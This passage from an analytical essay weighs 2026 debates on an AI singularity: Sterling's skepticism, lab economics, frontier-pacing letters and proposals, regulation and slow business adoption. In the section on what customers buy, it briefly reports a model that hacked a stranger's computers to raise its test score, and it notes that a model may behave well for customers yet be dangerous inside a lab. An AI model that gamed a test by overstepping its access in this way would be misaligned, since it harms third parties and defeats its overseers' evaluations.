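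ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. He had claimed less in his 2025 essay, where he called using AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI rewriting its own code without help.

Some people think talk of the Singularity is advertising. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, opens *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) with the line "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer." (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) In January 2026 Sterling told Lebkowsky that American science speculation had turned into market speculation, a kind of science fiction meant to support stock bubbles. He said that companies sell the Mars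 colony and not the satellite cloud.

In 2004 Sterling compared the Singularity to a dot-com idea without a business model, but AI now attracts heavy investment, and selling equipment for it is a large business. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI is the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and roughly 40% of the value of the stock market depends on it. Nvidia's quarterly results, which Xinhua reported in November 2026, imply that it sold about $108 billion of data-centre equipment in three months.

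### What the customers are buying

A bank that rents a coding assistant wants working code. Neither the bank nor most shareholders in AI companies have any interest in the end of the human era, so it is fair to ask whether they are paying for a Singularity or only for products.

In Altman's account, sales of AI services pay for data centres, and the data centres run more powerful systems that bring in more sales. The laboratories also use the coding assistants they sell to build the next model. The companies and their customers can keep this process going without wanting a Singularity.

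But a business model that pays for the early steps might not pay for the last one. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall until it is close to the cost of electricity. He says that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million queries costs

1,000,000 × 0.00034 × $0.10 = $34

A company that charged only this much per query would have to answer about 1,000 queries a day for every person on Earth to take in $100 billion a year, and all of that would go to pay for electricity. The comparison is a little unfair, because a long programming job uses far more electricity than one query. Still, what Altman calls "intelligence too cheap to meter" would greatly benefit customers but badly hurt anyone who had borrowed money to build data centres.

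A company can escape this only by selling something its competitors can't yet match. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of an existing ability falls about 13-fold a year, so the profit is in new ones. This gives every laboratory a commercial reason to keep building stronger models, even if its customers would be content with the ones they have. Selling products therefore does much more to encourage a Singularity than it appears to.

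Customers pay for machines that do as they are told, so a model that hacks a stranger's computers to improve its test score is a poor product. Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and according to Axios he said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Companies therefore have commercial reasons for caution too, and Sterling is right in the narrow sense that nobody would knowingly buy a machine that was about to take over. But buyers might not know, because a model can behave well for all its customers and still be dangerous when a laboratory puts thousands of copies to work on its successor.

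### The builders ask for brakes

In 2004 Sterling expected resistance to come from people like Bill Joy, but in 2026 much of it came from people who were building the technology.

On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause or slow the development of the most advanced models. Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's internal research, made the appeal in a blog post (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By 2 August Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including those of Sutskever, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Altman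 said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which is less than the headlines suggested. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking it to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. People who disagree about whether a slowdown will ever be necessary could therefore sign the same letter. The signers also admit that the tools don't exist yet. For example, there is no agreed way to check that a foreign laboratory has stopped training a model.

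Vinge argued that competition would defeat any attempt at restraint. The signers agree that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, but they reject his conclusion because they think competitors might be able to stop together.

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This description may be too pessimistic. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one laboratory, given its own choice and its rival's.

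| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is the best outcome | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning is dangerous for the winner too | 2 | 1 |

If winning alone is the best outcome, a laboratory does better by racing whether its rival races or slows down, which is the true prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will slow down still does better by racing. An agreement would need penalties large enough to make slowing down the better choice.

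If winning the AI race is dangerous even for the winner, a laboratory does best by matching what its rival does. It should slow down whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to slow down too. An agreement to slow down then needs only good inspectors, because each side would cheat only if it feared the other was cheating.

A great deal depends on what the competitors believe about AI. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the letter, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Someone who believes that sees no benefit in winning and should be easy to recruit for a treaty. An official who thinks of AI as a better missile, or an investor who thinks of it as a better search engine, faces the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks,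 as Vinge also believed.

China is the hardest case for a pause. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model anyone can download was about three months behind the best models on public sale. If that gap measures how fast Chinese developers could catch up, a purely American pause would keep the lead for about three months. Catching up might take longer, because some followers train their models on the answers of better ones and would have nothing new to copy if the leaders stopped.

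### What politicians can stop

Sterling predicted in 1994 that politicians would try to manage any new source of power, and they have begun to. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) released a statement in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to set up a joint pacing framework immediately. The lawmakers thought a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The laboratories' employees had already asked the government to help the laboratories coordinate.

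In the same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by December. The bill defines superintelligence partly by listing "precursor" traits that would also be illegal. *Reason* magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Sterling's old complaint that nobody had defined intelligence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban superhuman machines, though it was a weak argument against the machines themselves. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is easier to define but would be hard to enforce in companies where AI already writes most of the code.

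Governments can interfere with AI products. A June executive order asks AI companies to let the federal government evaluate their models before a wider release, according to ABC News. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This is good evidence for Sterling's view that people in power can act quickly when they are frightened. But a company barred from selling a model can still use it in its own research, and the ban might even free more chips for that research. To prevent a runaway, a government would have to control what happens inside the laboratory.

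### Six weeks, or about three days

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later.

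A six-week wait by one company can delay a dangerous ability by much less than six weeks because another laboratory may reach it in the meantime. Suppose one company would get there first and a second would follow ten days later. If the first company waits six weeks, the ability arrives ten days late. If only the second company waits, there is no delay. Research that continues during the wait shortens any delay further.

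This confirms Vinge's argument about as clearly as a model can, at least for restraint by one company. It supports the open letter equally well, because the delay could approach the full six weeks if every laboratory waited at the same time. But the model measures only when dangerous AI arrives. If Anthropic uses the time to protect its AI models from thieves, or to find out why one of them misbehaves, the world may be safer even if that date doesn't change.

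Amodei also wants legislation. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. He would also require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one.

A rule like that would limit the feedback loop directly, because a fixed wait stops the time for each round of improvement from shrinking towards zero. With a 60-day wait, a laboratory could build at most six generations of much stronger models a year, and with a 90-day wait, four. Progress could still be fast. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, models would improve 64-fold or 16-fold every year. But the rule would prevent a takeoff in Vinge's 100 hours unless a single generation made the whole jump, and it would give people some weeks to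 study each model before its successor existed. Its effect would depend on who decides what counts as "much stronger" and on whether other countries adopt the rule.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He has a point about the assessments and evaluators, since a rich company can afford them more easily than a new one. But the waiting period most burdens the company with the strongest model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic.

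Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day. They suggested that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which is a large concession from Altman, whose company describes itself as a superintelligence research company.

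Such limits need a scale, and Altman and Brockman took up Pachocki's suggestion of *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now at Anthropic, answered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He offered to cooperate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text.

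Kaplan's objection looks right. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models already beat people at this task, and nobody considered those models superhuman. Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several, since two companies that distrust each other could both check it on the same text.

### A quarter of businesses

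Outside the laboratories, AI is spreading more slowly than its abilities are growing. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

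The effect on profits is smaller still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for firms that use AI at all because the two surveys cover different kinds of company. "Any effect" is a low standard, and one might have expected more companies to meet it after a year of very fast technical progress.

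Altman wrote in 2025 that some scientists already said AI made them two or three times more productive. Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not doubled or tripled too. Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in his reply to Altman and includes an explanation he got from an OpenAI model, that pay rises only years after output does because of contracts, budgets and the way employers share out gains. That explanation is reasonable, and it describes a society that absorbs technology slowly.

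Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this slowness central to their view of the future in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the machines can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

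The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years after the first power stations opened. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which required new buildings, new layouts and managers who understood both. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is at the same stage as a factory with one big motor.

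This argument works well against anyone who expects a clever model to transform hospitals, courts and building sites in a year. It is much weaker against Good's runaway, which depends only on a few thousand people at a handful of companies who write their own software, choose their own tools and are keener on AI than almost anyone else. A hospital that takes ten years to replace its records system doesn't delay a training run. Consistent with this, METR estimates that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks. Over the same period, the share of companies where AI had any effect on profits stayed flat.

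If the runaway happened, slow institutions might give little protection. Altman trusts that people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz answers that nobody adapts to a decapitation, or to a competitor that is better at everything. He doubts that people have adapted even to the AI of 2025, and thinks they mostly ignore it because they are busy and don't know what it can do.

However, the laboratories aren't independent of the slower world outside. They need chips, power lines and building permits, and above all they need money. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year. If that grew by 70% a year, it would come to

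$40 billion × 1.7³ ≈ $197 billion

a year by late 2029, for one company. In the end this money has to come from customers who think they are getting their money's worth, and most companies in McKinsey's survey can't yet find an effect on their profits. Investors can cover the difference for a while, but not for ever.

Slow adoption could therefore stop a takeoff that needs ten years of rising investment, but it would do little to stop one that needs only two, because investors would probably stay patient for longer than that.

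### Mardi Gras, and Lent to follow

Sterling has kept writing about AI, and he still expects the excitement to end in regret. In July 2023, half a year after ChatGPT became famous, *It's Here!* (Sterling, 2023) described a "popular AI mania" and compared it to Mardi Gras, the carnival before Lent. Sterling thought it bad manners to lecture people dancing in the streets, but he was sure that penance and remorse would follow.

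The essay, which appeared in Newsweek, also shows how much had changed since 2013. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduces, Sterling says this craze differed in an important way from earlier ones, such as the market in digital collectibles, because the builders themselves were caught up in it. They were sharing their code and business plans in public, and "mobs of volunteers" were building AIs at fantastic speed. Ten years earlier he had written that nobody who mattered saw any reason to create a Singularity, but these volunteers were working on AI without asking such people.

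Sterling was more interested in the crowd's folklore than in its forecasts. In Newsweek, he described Roko's Basilisk, an imaginary future AI that punishes people who stand in the way of its creation. He thought that people who are deeply shaken, even highly technical people, need monsters to help them decide how to feel. This is a shrewd explanation of why the story spread, but it has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

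By January 2025, AI had improved enough for Sterling to distinguish the technology from the business built on it. In *State of the World 2025* (Sterling and Lebkowsky, 2025) he discussed "slop", the cheap machine-made text and pictures that fill the internet. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not win his Nobel prize in chemistry for slop. "Slop has commercial origins," he wrote, "it's a business practice." He also said that he read a great deal of machine translation and that it never turned into slop. This is more generous to AI than his 2006 remark that computers don't think, and it blames the glut on the people who sell it.

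A year later he admitted a failure of foresight. He had expected a future with fewer people because birth rates were falling, but he told Lebkowsky that he "didn't anticipate at all" a flood of "people-like statistical-parrot entities" that could hear, talk, see, translate and make jokes. He suggested that a shrinking society might use them to fill in where people are missing. The trend seemed so strange to him that it felt like a collective hallucination.

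He didn't say that he had been wrong about the Singularity, and his admission doesn't imply that he was, because talking machines fall well short of Vinge's test. But the admission weakens his argument from symptoms. In 2013 he looked for self-aware machines, found none, and concluded that nothing was happening. The machines that have arrived since can do many of the things he would once have expected only from a self-aware one, and it is still unclear whether they are aware of anything.

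In the same conversation, Sterling reported what programmers he respected were saying about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. One said that "we may be solving all of software", and another claimed to have godlike powers. This reminded Sterling of the acid tests, the LSD parties that the novelist Ken Kesey held in the 1960s. He wrote that he wouldn't believe the acid was godlike, but he was ready to believe that Claude Code was like acid.

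Some evidence supported his suspicion. In a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

But the comparison with LSD explains the tone of the enthusiasm for coding assistants better than it explains the results. An insight from an LSD trip usually vanishes when the drug wears off, while a program written with a coding assistant remains and anyone can run it. The tools have also improved enormously since that trial, and METR's later study of Anthropic did not rely only on people's impressions.

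A few days after the remark about acid, Sterling told his readers that technological wonder had a short shelf life. He advised them not to drink it all at once, and not to "bet-the-farm" when drunk on it. By the summer, Axios reported that a record one third of American wealth already depended on shares tied to AI.

Sterling's Lent could well take the form of a stock-market crash. A crash would not by itself refute a Singularity. People kept shopping online after the crash of 2000, and AI's customers could keep buying too, since a trained model still works after its maker's shares collapse. Research is more exposed, because each new generation of models has needed more money than the last, and investors supply much of it in advance. So a crash could slow progress in the laboratories while AI kept spreading steadily through offices and hospitals, the opposite of what was happening in 2026.
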